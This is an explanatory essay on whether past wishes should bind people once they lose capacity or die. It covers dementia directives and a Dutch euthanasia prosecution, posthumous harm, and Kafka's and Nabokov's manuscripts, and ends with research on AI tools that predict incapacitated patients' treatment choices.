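In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) finds a problem with using a single threshold, where a person's old wishes count only once she can no longer care about anything. His example is Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family but now happily gives them to neighbours. Suppose she still cares about pleasing people at 85 but can't care about anything by 88. Her old wish wouldn't count at 85 but would count again at 88. It would be odd for her interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family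 to disappear and return like this.

Franklin-Hall instead looks at each lost value separately. If the person still understands what she used to value and why, she has changed her mind, and her new view replaces the old one. If she no longer understands it, she has lost the value without rejecting it, so it still counts alongside whatever she cares about now. He applies this to a person's well-being and does not claim to settle questions of life and death. But Margo's family could use the idea by reminding her that she used to say she would rather die than live like this, and asking what she thinks now. They would have good reason to think she had revised her view if she understood and explained why she no longer agreed, but not if she smiled and changed the subject.

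### Whether Margo is still the same person

Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions fail if dementia turns Margo into someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained personal identity through psychological connections, such as memories and lasting character traits. Severe dementia destroys most of these connections. If too few remain, the directive is one person's instruction to let a different person die.

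Wijsbek and Nys reply that human beings become persons gradually after birth, as memory and reason develop, and that some stop being persons before they die. Margo may no longer be a person in this sense, but she is still the same human being, and her directive was about that human being. If she were a different human being, severe dementia would have brought a new one into existence, her husband would already be a widower, and her executors could start distributing her estate.

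The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend directives even if the patient is no longer the same person who wrote them. They suggest that if the writer's successor is not a person at all, the writer has something like a property right over it, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. But a corpse, unlike Margo, can't enjoy anything, so the comparison is hard to accept in her case.

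Jeff McMahan thinks the same individual survives dementia, but that people have less reason to care about their past and future selves when the psychological connections are weak. Margo's old wishes would then matter less to her now, and her present pleasures would have mattered less to her earlier self. He still sides with the earlier self, partly because that part of her life was longer and more unified. He also assumes that someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in staying alive, which is hard to believe of Margo.

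Doctors can often avoid this debate. As Franklin-Hall points out, a patient can lose an important value but keep enough of her memory and personality that nobody doubts she is the same person.

### Experiences people cannot judge in advance

Some experiences may be impossible to assess beforehand. Howard's *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* explains the philosopher L. A. Paul's distinction between two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their priorities and sense of who they are. Having a child can be both, so a woman deciding whether to have one can't fully know what it will be like or what she will care about afterwards.

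Emily Walsh has applied this idea to dementia. A healthy woman may think that a life spent watching *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, would be worthless, but enjoy it once she has dementia. If Walsh is right, better leaflets about dementia would not fully solve the problem that worries Dresser, because people can get the missing information only by having the illness.

Wijsbek and Nys answer that people can learn a good deal about dementia from patients in the early stages and from watching relatives. They can, but a daughter who has watched her mother suffer still can't be sure her own illness will follow the same course. Their stronger reply is that many people's main objection to dementia isn't how it feels. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that being happy with *Teletubbies* "would not detract from the horror; it would rather be its culmination".

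Whether Margo's happiness counts against her refusal of treatment therefore depends on why she refused. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her happiness shows that she was wrong, and her doctors have reason to doubt that she meant the refusal to apply to her present condition. If she didn't want her life to end in dementia even if she was content, her happiness is not evidence against the refusal. If she had only ticked a box marked "dementia", her doctors could not tell from the directive which reason she had.

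Wijsbek and Nys argue that being content with severe dementia differs from adapting to a disability, because patients with severe dementia can't compare their new life with their old standards. Margo's contentment is therefore not a considered judgement that her earlier wishes were wrong. But it can still matter, just as a baby's comfort matters even though the baby has no opinion about how its life should go.

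### The Dutch euthanasia case

In April 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, relying on a request she had written earlier. Wijsbek and Nys call her Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, Mrs Cornel signed a euthanasia request with a personal clause about dementia, and she updated it in 2015. Her doctors believed she had capacity both times.

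In both versions she wrote that she did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia, but she described the timing of euthanasia differently. In 2012 she asked for it when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. The Dutch phrase, which Pans (2022) reproduces, is closer to "still has some capacity to decide". In 2015 she asked for it "when I deem the time is right". Read literally, neither version clearly covers a patient who can no longer decide. But a geriatrician had told her that the Dutch medical association required patients to confirm their request at the time, so she may have chosen the later wording to fit that rule.

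She had also accepted that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious". This directly addresses the conflict in Margo's case. However, the sentence was printed on the form, so it is weaker evidence of what she had thought about than her own words would have been.

Mrs Cornel moved to a nursing home in March 2016. She cried a lot, hit and scratched staff, and searched the corridors at night for her husband. She said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician Marinou Arends asked her on three occasions whether Arends should help her die, Mrs Cornel never said yes, and once answered that this would be going too far. Her family, the staff and two independent doctors agreed that she was suffering unbearably. Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose during the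 injection, and her son-in-law laid her back while Arends finished it.

*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes the decisions made before the Supreme Court's ruling.

| Body | Decision |
|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The request was unclear, and Arends should have treated the movement as possible resistance |
| Medical disciplinary court | Doctors may not interpret an ambiguous request, and Arends should have tried to discuss it with the patient. She received a warning |
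| District court, 2019 | Conversations with doctors and relatives made the request clear, and the law did not require the patient to confirm it aloud. Arends was not guilty |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | The district court had made no error |

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in the event of advanced dementia that leaves the patient unable to express her will. Doctors can interpret the request using other evidence of what she intended. They must not act on it if her words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she described. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, although dementia alone can cause such suffering. If she may behave unpredictably, the doctor can sedate her first.

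Margo could not receive euthanasia under these rules because she is not suffering, so the Dutch courts didn't have to choose between Dworkin and his critics. Mrs Cornel's request and her present suffering both favoured euthanasia, though her answers to Arends did not. Asscher and van de Vathorst would go further than the law and follow a request even from a patient who seems content. Wijsbek and Nys think that patients have no right to make a doctor kill them, but that treating people against their will violates their autonomy. On that view, Margo's doctors could refuse to give her a lethal injection but would have strong reason to withhold antibiotics.

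English law does not allow euthanasia, but Margo's refusal of antibiotics could bind her doctors, and she no longer has the capacity to withdraw it. However, a refusal is invalid if the person has since acted in a way "clearly inconsistent" with it, and the rule doesn't explicitly require capacity at the time of the act. A lawyer could therefore argue that Margo's evident enjoyment of life invalidates her refusal.

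The Dutch review committees changed their guidance in November 2020 to follow the ruling. NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) reported that a written request would remain valid even if a patient with severe dementia no longer knew what they were saying. Doctors still rarely act on such requests. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees have received between 2 and 11 cases a year since 2015. Quebec began accepting advance requests for assisted dying in October 2024.

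Coers and colleagues interviewed people involved in 14 Dutch cases, seven of which ended in euthanasia. The patient had clearly lost capacity in only two of those seven. The interviews date from 2020, so practice may have changed. Doctors wanted to see the suffering for themselves but found behaviour hard to interpret. One doctor took a man's ability to dance as a sign that his life was still acceptable, but the man's wife described repeated falls and nights of anguished shouting. Other doctors worried that relatives were describing their own distress. A surrogate who wants to know how a patient feels should therefore ask people who see the patient at different times of day, including some who are not family.

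### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements, known as Ulysses contracts. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that she wants her doctors to admit her to hospital when she next becomes manic, even if she objects. She may know from experience that when manic she spends her savings and feels certain nothing is wrong.

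Unlike Margo, she has already been through the illness, and after treatment she will probably be able to say whether her doctors did the right thing. If she is angry, she can tear up the contract. If she keeps it after three episodes, knowing that she could change it, her family has much better evidence of a considered preference than Margo's family could get from one untested directive. A contract written after only a first episode would be less reliable.

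Her later approval does not by itself give the doctors authority to treat her. Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood in writing, then becomes deranged and asks for a transfusion. He thinks the doctors should follow the written refusal, and that the man would be appalled to recover and learn that they had ignored it. But if the man had capacity and found that he wanted to live, Dworkin thinks they should give him the blood, even if they were confident that he would regret it tomorrow. The doctors could predict regret in both cases, but only in the second was the man able to change his mind when he asked for blood.

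Approval after treatment also needs interpretation. A psychiatric patient may tell her doctors they were right because she wants to go home. Howard describes cancer patients who chose very harsh chemotherapy and a transplant because they thought the only alternative was death. Afterwards, a significant number said they would not agree to it again. They had learned what the treatment was like, but they were also judging it after surviving. It would help to ask again months later, and to have someone outside the treatment team ask.

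### Which viewpoint is more reflective

People with dementia tend to have the information and the calm judgement that a considered preference requires at different times.

| Viewpoint | Can she weigh the condition against her other values? | Does she know what it is like? |
|---|---|---|
| Margo before dementia | Yes | Only from watching or hearing about others |
| Margo with advanced dementia | No | Yes, though she may be unable to describe it |
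| A woman who is well between manic episodes | Yes | Yes, as far as she remembers |

Neither Margo's earlier viewpoint nor her present one is fully reflective. Her directive is better evidence of what she wanted her life as a whole to be like, and her present behaviour is better evidence of how she feels. Carers can sometimes respect both a person's earlier wishes and their present feelings. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, a care home resident who used to value privacy and now walks around half-dressed without minding. Staff could help him dress and close his door without making his days any worse.

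No such compromise is possible with antibiotics, so Margo's doctors have to decide whether her earlier refusal or her present wishes should have authority. The case for following the refusal is strongest if she refused treatment even after considering that she might be happy, and can no longer understand why she cared. It is much weaker if she ticked a box because she was afraid of suffering.

Someone with early dementia has some experience of the illness and may still have capacity, so she can narrow the gap between the two viewpoints. Her doctor could ask her at that stage whether she stands by her directive. If Ruth had been worried about dementia, she could have helped her son most by writing down what he should do if she seemed happy.

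## Whether the wishes of the dead bind the living

Margo's doctors could at least see whether she was enjoying her day. Once Ruth has died, nothing her son does can please or upset her. Many people would still feel that he had let her down if he sold the house in March, but it is hard to say whom he would have hurt, or when.

### The missing victim

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, applies the same reasoning to events after death and puts it as a dilemma. In Ruth's case it runs as follows:

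1. If selling the house harms Ruth, it harms her either before or after her death.
2. It can't harm her afterwards, because she no longer exists.
3. It can't harm her before, because a sale in March can't change what had already happened.

So the sale does not harm her. The argument assumes that there is no afterlife.

George Pitcher rejected the third step in 1984. He thought the victim was the living woman who made the request on Monday. If her son later sells the house, she already had a wish on Monday that was going to fail, and that was a misfortune for her at the time. Pitcher's example was Bishop Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If William had had an inherited condition that made an early death certain, Berkeley would have had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, even if Berkeley never knew it and died first.

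This does not require the future to cause anything in the past. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette was not her last. Joel Feinberg came to agree with Pitcher. In the 1970s he had proposed that a person's interests outlive her and are themselves harmed, but he gave this up in 1984 because it treated each interest as a little person.

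Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, objects that if the future is open, it was not yet true on Monday that the house would be sold. He also objects that no life would ever be complete. A philosopher's life would get worse when someone destroyed his masterpiece after his death, better when a copy turned up two centuries later, and worse again when everyone forgot it. Heathwood answers the first point by saying that even if Ruth's wish fails only in March, its failure is a fact about the wish and doesn't act on the past. Defenders of Pitcher can accept the second point by saying that later generations learn more about how well the philosopher's life went.

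Joan Callahan objected in 1987 that Ruth's son would be to blame on Monday, before he had done anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that the blame can begin with the sale even if the harm came earlier. Ernest Partridge's 1981 criticism is harder to answer. He held that people have an interest in something only if they stand to gain or lose by it, and nothing that happens in March can change any part of Ruth's finished life. *The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes his view that it is absurd to say "We owe X to P, and there is no P".

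In *Dead Wrong* (2019), David Boonin argues that acts done after a person's death can harm her. The University of Colorado Boulder's *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (2019) summarises his argument in three claims: an act can wrongfully harm a living person without affecting her experience; if so, frustrating her desires is one way to do it; and if that is so, the act can come after her death. Philosophers often support the first claim with Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back, though he never finds out or suffers for it. Partridge denied that even this man is harmed. He suspected that readers can't help imagining that the ridicule will reach the man. Partridge and Boonin agree that either secret and posthumous betrayal can both harm a person or neither can, so anyone who thinks the man's life is going badly has a good reason to think that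 Ruth's son could harm her.

### Wishes that nobody holds any more

A more serious problem is that a dead person's wish is always a past wish, and people usually ignore past wishes. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, skipping the ride doesn't harm him. The same reasoning would apply to Ruth, since she no longer wants anything.

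Heathwood considers several ways to separate the two cases. Some wishes apply only while the person still has them. A woman may want a walk this evening only if she still feels like it then, but nobody wants a particular kind of funeral only if they still want it on the day. However, a six-year-old might insist on the roller coaster "even if I don't want to any more", and that wish still wouldn't bind anyone when he was fifty. Another suggested difference is that the son changed his mind, whereas Ruth died. But people would also ignore his old wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Finally, frustrating an old wish might harm someone in the past, where the harm no longer matters to anyone's decisions. But that would excuse selling the house as well as skipping the ride.

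None of these fully succeeds. The contrast between dying and changing one's mind still helps Ruth's son, because it suggests asking whether she would have changed hers. If the house turned out to need repairs he couldn't afford, she might well have told him to sell. Her death prevented her from withdrawing the request, so he shouldn't take the fact that she never withdrew it as a sign that she would have stood by it.

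What the wish is about also matters. Derek Parfit described sympathizing with a sick stranger and wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it, Parfit's own life has not gone any better. He suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Ruth's wishes about her burial would pass this test, and a wish that her son become an accountant would probably fail it. Her request about the house falls somewhere in between, because it had been her home but would now be his.

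### Promises, confidence and loyalty

Hauskeller and Partridge think people can wrong the dead without harming them. If they are right, Ruth's son may have a duty to keep the house even if selling it would not harm her.

If he said yes on Monday, he made a promise to a living woman, and her death did not cancel it. She can no longer release him, and no relative, or chatbot imitating her, can do it in her place. This makes a deathbed promise unusually hard to get out of, so he has to ask when she would have released him. According to the Inquirer's *Must we honor the wishes of the dead?*, the philosopher Barry Lam denies that such promises are unconditional. He also can't promise away what belongs to someone else, so a promise would not entitle him to keep the hospice's third. If he said nothing on Monday, he made no promise. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, describes Jimmy, whose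 late mother devoted much of her working life to a laundromat. Ott thinks Jimmy has no duty to keep it open, since nobody is left to whom he could owe one.

Partridge based duties concerning the dead on the interests of the living. Alfred Nobel set up his prizes because he expected people to carry out his will. If each generation overturned the wills of the last, nobody could count on providing for the people and causes they cared about. This is a good reason to have a reliable law of wills but a weaker reason to keep a private promise, because if Ruth's son breaks his and nobody finds out, nobody loses confidence in such promises. Partridge could reply that the dying would get little comfort from promises that everyone knew were binding only when someone might check. But people also want to run their own lives without being bound by their great-grandparents' wishes, so even a practice designed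 for their benefit would have exceptions.

Ruth's son may also keep the house out of loyalty, because ignoring his mother's last request would be a poor way to treat someone he loved. De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, extends a similar attitude to strangers. He thinks that because the dead cannot defend themselves, the living should speak of respecting and protecting them rather than of their rights. But respect rarely requires one particular act. The son could sell the house and still show respect by keeping his mother's desk. Loyalty may also give little reason to obey a violent parent, however clear the parent's wishes were.

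### Kafka's instruction to Max Brod

Franz Kafka died in 1924, aged 40, leaving three unpublished novels. His friend Max Brod found two undated notes in Kafka's desk, both addressed to Brod. In one, Kafka asked him to burn every manuscript, diary and letter unread. In the other, which Brod thought was older, Kafka exempted six works and asked him to burn the rest. Brod burned nothing and, according to the London Review of Books' *Who Owns Kafka?*, published the novels between 1925 and 1927.

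*The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod* (Cohen, 2015) examines Max Brod's reasons for not burning Kafka's papers, as Kafka's notes had asked. Kafka had told Brod that his will would ask for this, and Brod had answered that he would refuse. Brod argued that if Kafka had really meant it, he would have chosen another executor. He added that Kafka wrote the notes when he was at his most self-critical, was happier in his last year and had since released new stories for publication.

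Kafka's choice of Brod as executor is weaker evidence that he wanted his manuscripts saved than Brod made it seem. Brod was his closest friend and already had many of the manuscripts, so he was an obvious person to ask even if Kafka did want them burned. Suppose Kafka was equally likely, at first, to have wanted them burned or saved. If there was a 50% chance he would ask Brod if he wanted them burned, and a 90% chance if he wanted them saved, the choice raises the probability that he wanted them saved only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Brod, who wanted to publish, is also the source for the conversation.

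The other evidence is mixed. Kafka never sent the notes, and he was still reading the proofs of a story collection on his deathbed. But his companion Dora Diamant said he had wanted to burn all his writing. In Literary Hub's *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*, she recalls burning some of his papers in front of him while he lay ill. He clearly wanted those papers burned, but her account also shows that he knew someone more willing than Brod to burn his work.

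Brod's refusal matters more to the question of promises. He had promised nothing, and Kafka knew not to rely on him, so Brod could not have broken his word. On Pitcher's view, he may still have harmed Kafka if Kafka wanted the papers destroyed. Brod wrote that the quality of the work would have led him to publish it even if he had been sure Kafka wanted it destroyed. The benefit to readers could outweigh a harm to Kafka, but it doesn't show that there was none. The novelist Milan Kundera said he would have published the novels too, but would have admitted that he was doing wrong. He criticised Brod for publishing the diaries, which violated Kafka's privacy. Even someone who puts readers first could agree with him about the diaries, since they added less to literature than the novels did and were more intrusive.

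### Nabokov's unfinished novel

Vladimir Nabokov died in 1977, leaving 138 index cards for a novel, *The Original of Laura*, and an instruction to burn them. *Nabokov's unfinished work is published* (Kan, 2018) places the instruction in his will, but Electric Literature's *The Lost Nabokov Novel That Was Almost Burned* describes a deathbed request that his wife Véra promised to carry out. She put the cards in a Swiss bank vault instead. When she died in 1991, the decision passed to their son Dmitri, who had the novel published in 2009.

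Dmitri, unlike Véra, had not promised to burn the cards, so he needed some other reason to do it. He argued that his father had not really wanted them burned. According to *Dmitri Nabokov* (Williamson, 2012), he said that his father had listed *Laura* among his most important books and would have finished it without death "staring him in the face". But Nabokov left the instruction in case he did not finish. The novelist Edmund White suggested that a writer who really wants something destroyed burns it himself. That doesn't fit Nabokov, who kept writing almost to his last day and could not burn a book he still hoped to complete.

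Dmitri had better evidence in his father's lectures, where Nabokov had told students it was fortunate that Brod disobeyed Kafka. Still, people can be glad that someone ignored another writer's wishes without consenting to have their own ignored. Dmitri also had a conflict of interest. He was ill and had large medical bills, and his cousin Ivan thought he published mainly for the money. Someone who will profit from one reading of a wish should ask for stronger evidence before accepting that reading.

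Véra locked the cards away, which kept both options open. It makes sense for a relative who doubts whether a wish was serious to avoid anything irreversible. But she lived another fourteen years without deciding, which left the choice to someone who had promised nothing and knew less about what she and her husband had said to each other.

### Organ donors whose families object

Under the *Human Tissue Act 2004*, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person's consent is legally enough for their organs to be donated after death. In practice, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ transplant waiting list hits record high*, donation goes ahead only with the family's support. Kidney Care UK's *NHS Blood and Transplant calls on people to register their decision* reports that 167 UK families overruled a relative's registered or expressed decision to donate in the latest year.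 Another 602 did not support donation where the law presumed consent because the person had recorded no decision. Those 602 had a better case, since failing to opt out is weak evidence of wanting to donate. When families knew the person had made their wishes clear, almost 90% supported donation.

A family may object because the donor had changed their mind. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* explains that staff in England discuss a registered decision with relatives to check that it was the last one the person made. If it was, the relatives' distress is not evidence about the donor's wishes. *Beyond individual willingness* describes people who would donate their own organs but hesitate to authorise donation by a close relative who has died. So a brother's refusal may not reflect what he would want for himself, let alone what the donor wanted.

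Even if the dead have no interests, there is a strong case for following the donor's decision. Relatives can suffer, unlike the donor, but so can patients waiting for a transplant. Kidney Care UK estimates that family refusals together mean more than 2,000 missed opportunities for transplants. The main argument for letting families refuse concerns trust. *Mapping trust relationships in organ donation and transplantation* warns that removing organs against relatives' will could damage their confidence in the health system, though it adds that giving them the final decision devalues the donor's.

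Registered refusals are a harder test because patients on the waiting list would benefit from overriding the dead person's wish. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* argues that these patients' need can justify taking organs despite the family's feelings. Someone who would still respect the refusal could argue, following Pitcher's theory, that doing so protects the person who made it. Partridge's approach gives a different reason, that the living would be frightened if they knew doctors would ignore their refusals. This reason would be weaker in a society where few people minded being overruled.

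### How the law limits the dead

The legal scholar Smolensky observes that judges and legislators are especially willing to honour the wishes of the dead where this does little harm to the living. By contrast, in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975), a Missouri appeal court stopped an executor from demolishing a woman's house, although her will ordered it, because demolition would have hurt the neighbours and wasted most of the property's value.

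The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future people can control who will own their property. Traditionally, a future gift had to be certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the testator died. For wills made since April 2010, English law generally uses a fixed period of 125 years. If Ruth had left the house to her first descendant to become a doctor, the gift would fail if none had qualified within that period, and nobody would have to decide whether her wish still made sense. The rule reflects that she could not have known her distant descendants or what they would need. Some American states have abolished it for trusts, so property in these trusts can stay under a dead person's conditions indefinitely.

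Charitable trusts can last forever in England too, and their purposes may become pointless. Lam remarks in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* that paying for cancer research is good only in a world that has cancer. When a gift's purpose has become pointless, courts can redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson, who died in 1861, left money for a campaign to end slavery in the United States. Slavery had been abolished by the time his case was decided in 1867, and the Massachusetts court applied the money to educating freed slaves. In England, the *Charities Act 2011* requires attention to both the spirit of the original gift and present social and economic conditions.

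Under cy-près, a court treats a wish as a means to the donor's purpose and changes the means before the purpose. The doctrine therefore works best when somebody knows what that purpose was. If the hospice had closed before Ruth died, a court could normally redirect her gift only if she had a general charitable intention, not just an attachment to that hospice.

Someone else's need can also outweigh a wish that is clear and still makes sense. Under the *Inheritance (Provision for Family and Dependants) Act 1975*, certain relatives and dependants can ask an English court for reasonable financial provision from an estate. Melita Jackson left most of her £486,000 estate to animal charities and nothing to her daughter, Heather Ilott, from whom she had been estranged for most of 26 years. In 2017 the Supreme Court restored a £50,000 award to Ilott, who was living on a low income. The award overrode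 Mrs Jackson's wishes only as far as the court thought her daughter's maintenance required, and the charities kept most of the rest.

The court has to consider the facts at the date of the hearing. Ruth's son would probably get nothing extra if he had a good income, because the will already leaves him two thirds of the estate. If he had become too ill to work since Ruth signed the will, and his share was not enough to live on, a judge could give him part of the hospice's third.

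## AI that predicts what an incapacitated patient would choose

If Ruth's refusal of ventilation did not cover a treatable infection, her doctors needed another way to find out what she would have wanted. Relatives correctly predict a patient's wishes only about two thirds of the time. Researchers have proposed two kinds of program that might help her son. The Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, would show him what people like his mother usually choose. The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would try to predict her own choice from records she left behind. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), a review in Critical Care, reports that no hospital has successfully put such a program into practice. It attributes this to designers building general substitutes for advance directives instead of tools for a particular setting, such as intensive care after a brain injury.

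### Predicting from other people's answers

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the P3 in 2014. Researchers would first survey a large, representative sample of the public. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) write that the survey would ask about people's age, education, religion and health, their attitudes and relevant experiences, and which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model would then link people's characteristics to their choices. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her characteristics and the decision they faced, and the program would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment.

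Suppose 400 people in the survey closely resemble Ruth, and 280 of them would accept a few days on a ventilator for pneumonia. The P3 would estimate a 70% chance that she would accept. It would give the same figure for every patient with her characteristics, whatever that patient had said or done.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the figure. As a discussion aid, it would be one more thing for Ruth's son and her doctors to consider. As a weak default, it would settle the matter unless he objected. As a strong default, it would settle the matter unless he had a compelling reason to think it conflicted with her values, such as something she had told him.

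In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares predicting a patient's choice from a survey to sentencing an offender by the reoffending rate of his racial group. Sharadin argues that a judge should consider only what makes this offender likely to reoffend, and doctors only what made this patient want or not want the treatment. The comparison is weaker when nobody knows anything else about the patient. Her doctors have to do something, and ignoring the survey would not bring them closer to her own reasons.

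### Predicting from the patient's own records

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed the P4 to meet objections of this kind. It would use a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It would work like this:

1. Developers gather text that the patient wrote or that describes her, ideally with permission she gave in advance and otherwise with her surrogate's.
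2. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this text so that its output follows the same patterns. They can give important material, such as medical records, more influence by running the model through it more times.
3. Doctors describe the patient's condition and ask what she would want.
4. The model predicts which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences are.
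5. Her surrogate and doctors consider the prediction alongside everything else they know.

Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial nutrition and hydration. A P3 might find that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 might find from her own writing that she would want it.

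Developers could also skip the fine-tuning and include the patient's words in each question, a method called prompting. This gives the model her exact words, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) clarify that the P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. For example, it should not turn down an intravenous drug just because she would have refused it out of a fear of needles. This target is close to a considered preference. But somebody has to decide which fears to discount, and Ruth's dread of ventilators could be a phobia or a conviction.

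When they wrote this reply, they had not finished a prototype. One of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

### Tests of accuracy

The largest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), used survey answers rather than emails or messages. The researchers trained three models to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing and retirement would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of information found in health records, and the third added more about the person's preferences. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on a different remaining fifth. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own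 partners.

The comparison with partners is encouraging, but always predicting "yes" might have been nearly as accurate as the best model. Meier and colleagues used the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 65.2% of their respondents wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, only five or six percentage points below the best model. Few of Meier and colleagues' respondents knew how rarely CPR works. A program that predicted such answers perfectly would reproduce patients' mistaken beliefs along with their values.

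In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They created 50 artificial patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of the other 20 correctly. With five examples it scored 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. With ten it scored 64%, and further examples helped much less.

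GPT-4 may have learned mostly what cancer patients in general prefer. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues link the 70% figure to data in which patients wanted much the same things, and say it is unclear whether a model can predict how individuals differ. Newer models may do better, but the same doubt applies to any score that doesn't separate predicting what the individual patient wants from predicting what patients in general want.

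A program can predict how many people in a group will choose something without having any information about the individual members. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would accept a treatment, and a program predicts acceptance for 70 patients picked at random. Its total is right, but on average it would be right about only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in digital twins, which are language models set up to imitate particular people, in this case using their answers to earlier surveys. The twins could reproduce the average results of behavioural studies but gave little information about which people differed from the average. The studies were not about medical treatment, so a P4 with relevant medical records might do better.

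Supporters of the P4 often cite a more favourable 2024 study, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and built a digital twin of each one. The twins matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues comment that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the twins match 0.85 × 80% = 68% of answers, the same as the usual figure for surrogates. This comparison is rough, because many survey questions offer more than two answers and are harder to guess than a yes-or-no question about treatment.

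### What surrogates and patients do with a prediction

An accurate prediction helps only if surrogates act on it. Suppose a model correctly predicts the choices of 80 out of 100 patients. Their surrogates get 55 right on their own and 62 right after seeing the model's predictions. They would have gotten 80 right by copying the model, so they must have rejected at least 18 correct predictions.

If surrogates behaved like this, a P4 that served only as a discussion aid would do little good. Making it a strong default would take more advantage of its accuracy, but would also override some relatives who know something missing from the model's data. Patients with no relatives or close friends have the most to gain from a strong default, since it wouldn't override anyone who knows them.

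The prediction can also influence the patient. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train a program to make decisions about CPR for them. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to make those decisions. In each of five scenarios, participants made their own choice, then read the program's recommendation and its reasons. They agreed with the program in 65 of 75 cases (87%). In nine of those cases, they had originally chosen the opposite, so the program had matched their first choice only 56 times (75%). The participants who switched may have been persuaded by the quality of the reasons or only by how fluently they were written. Asking them again a week later, without showing them the program's reasons, would help to show which.

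Even a clear statement of a patient's values may have little effect on a model's advice. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave two case descriptions, one about cancer and one about a heart problem, to four language models released in 2025. He added a sentence about what the patient wanted, for example that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their recommended treatment from 1 to 5. Every response mentioned the patient's values, but the ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4. Telling one model to list the patient's values before it answered did not increase the effect.

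Two cases are too few to show how models would behave across medicine, and the ratings came from the models themselves. A small change may also be right if the patient's condition leaves few options. But if a program's output said that it had taken his mother's independence into account, Ruth's son could not assume that this had changed the answer much. He could test it by removing the statement about independence and asking again.

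### Which records should count

Anyone choosing training data for a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) has to decide how much to trust what people say and how much to trust what they do.

| Records | What they contain | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and social media posts | What she told particular people | She may have wanted to please or impress them |
| Purchases and browsing history | What she did | The same purchase fits many motives |
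| Health records | Treatments she accepted or refused | Her earlier illnesses may have been very different |
| Answers about imagined illnesses | What she said she would want | She may have imagined the illness wrongly |
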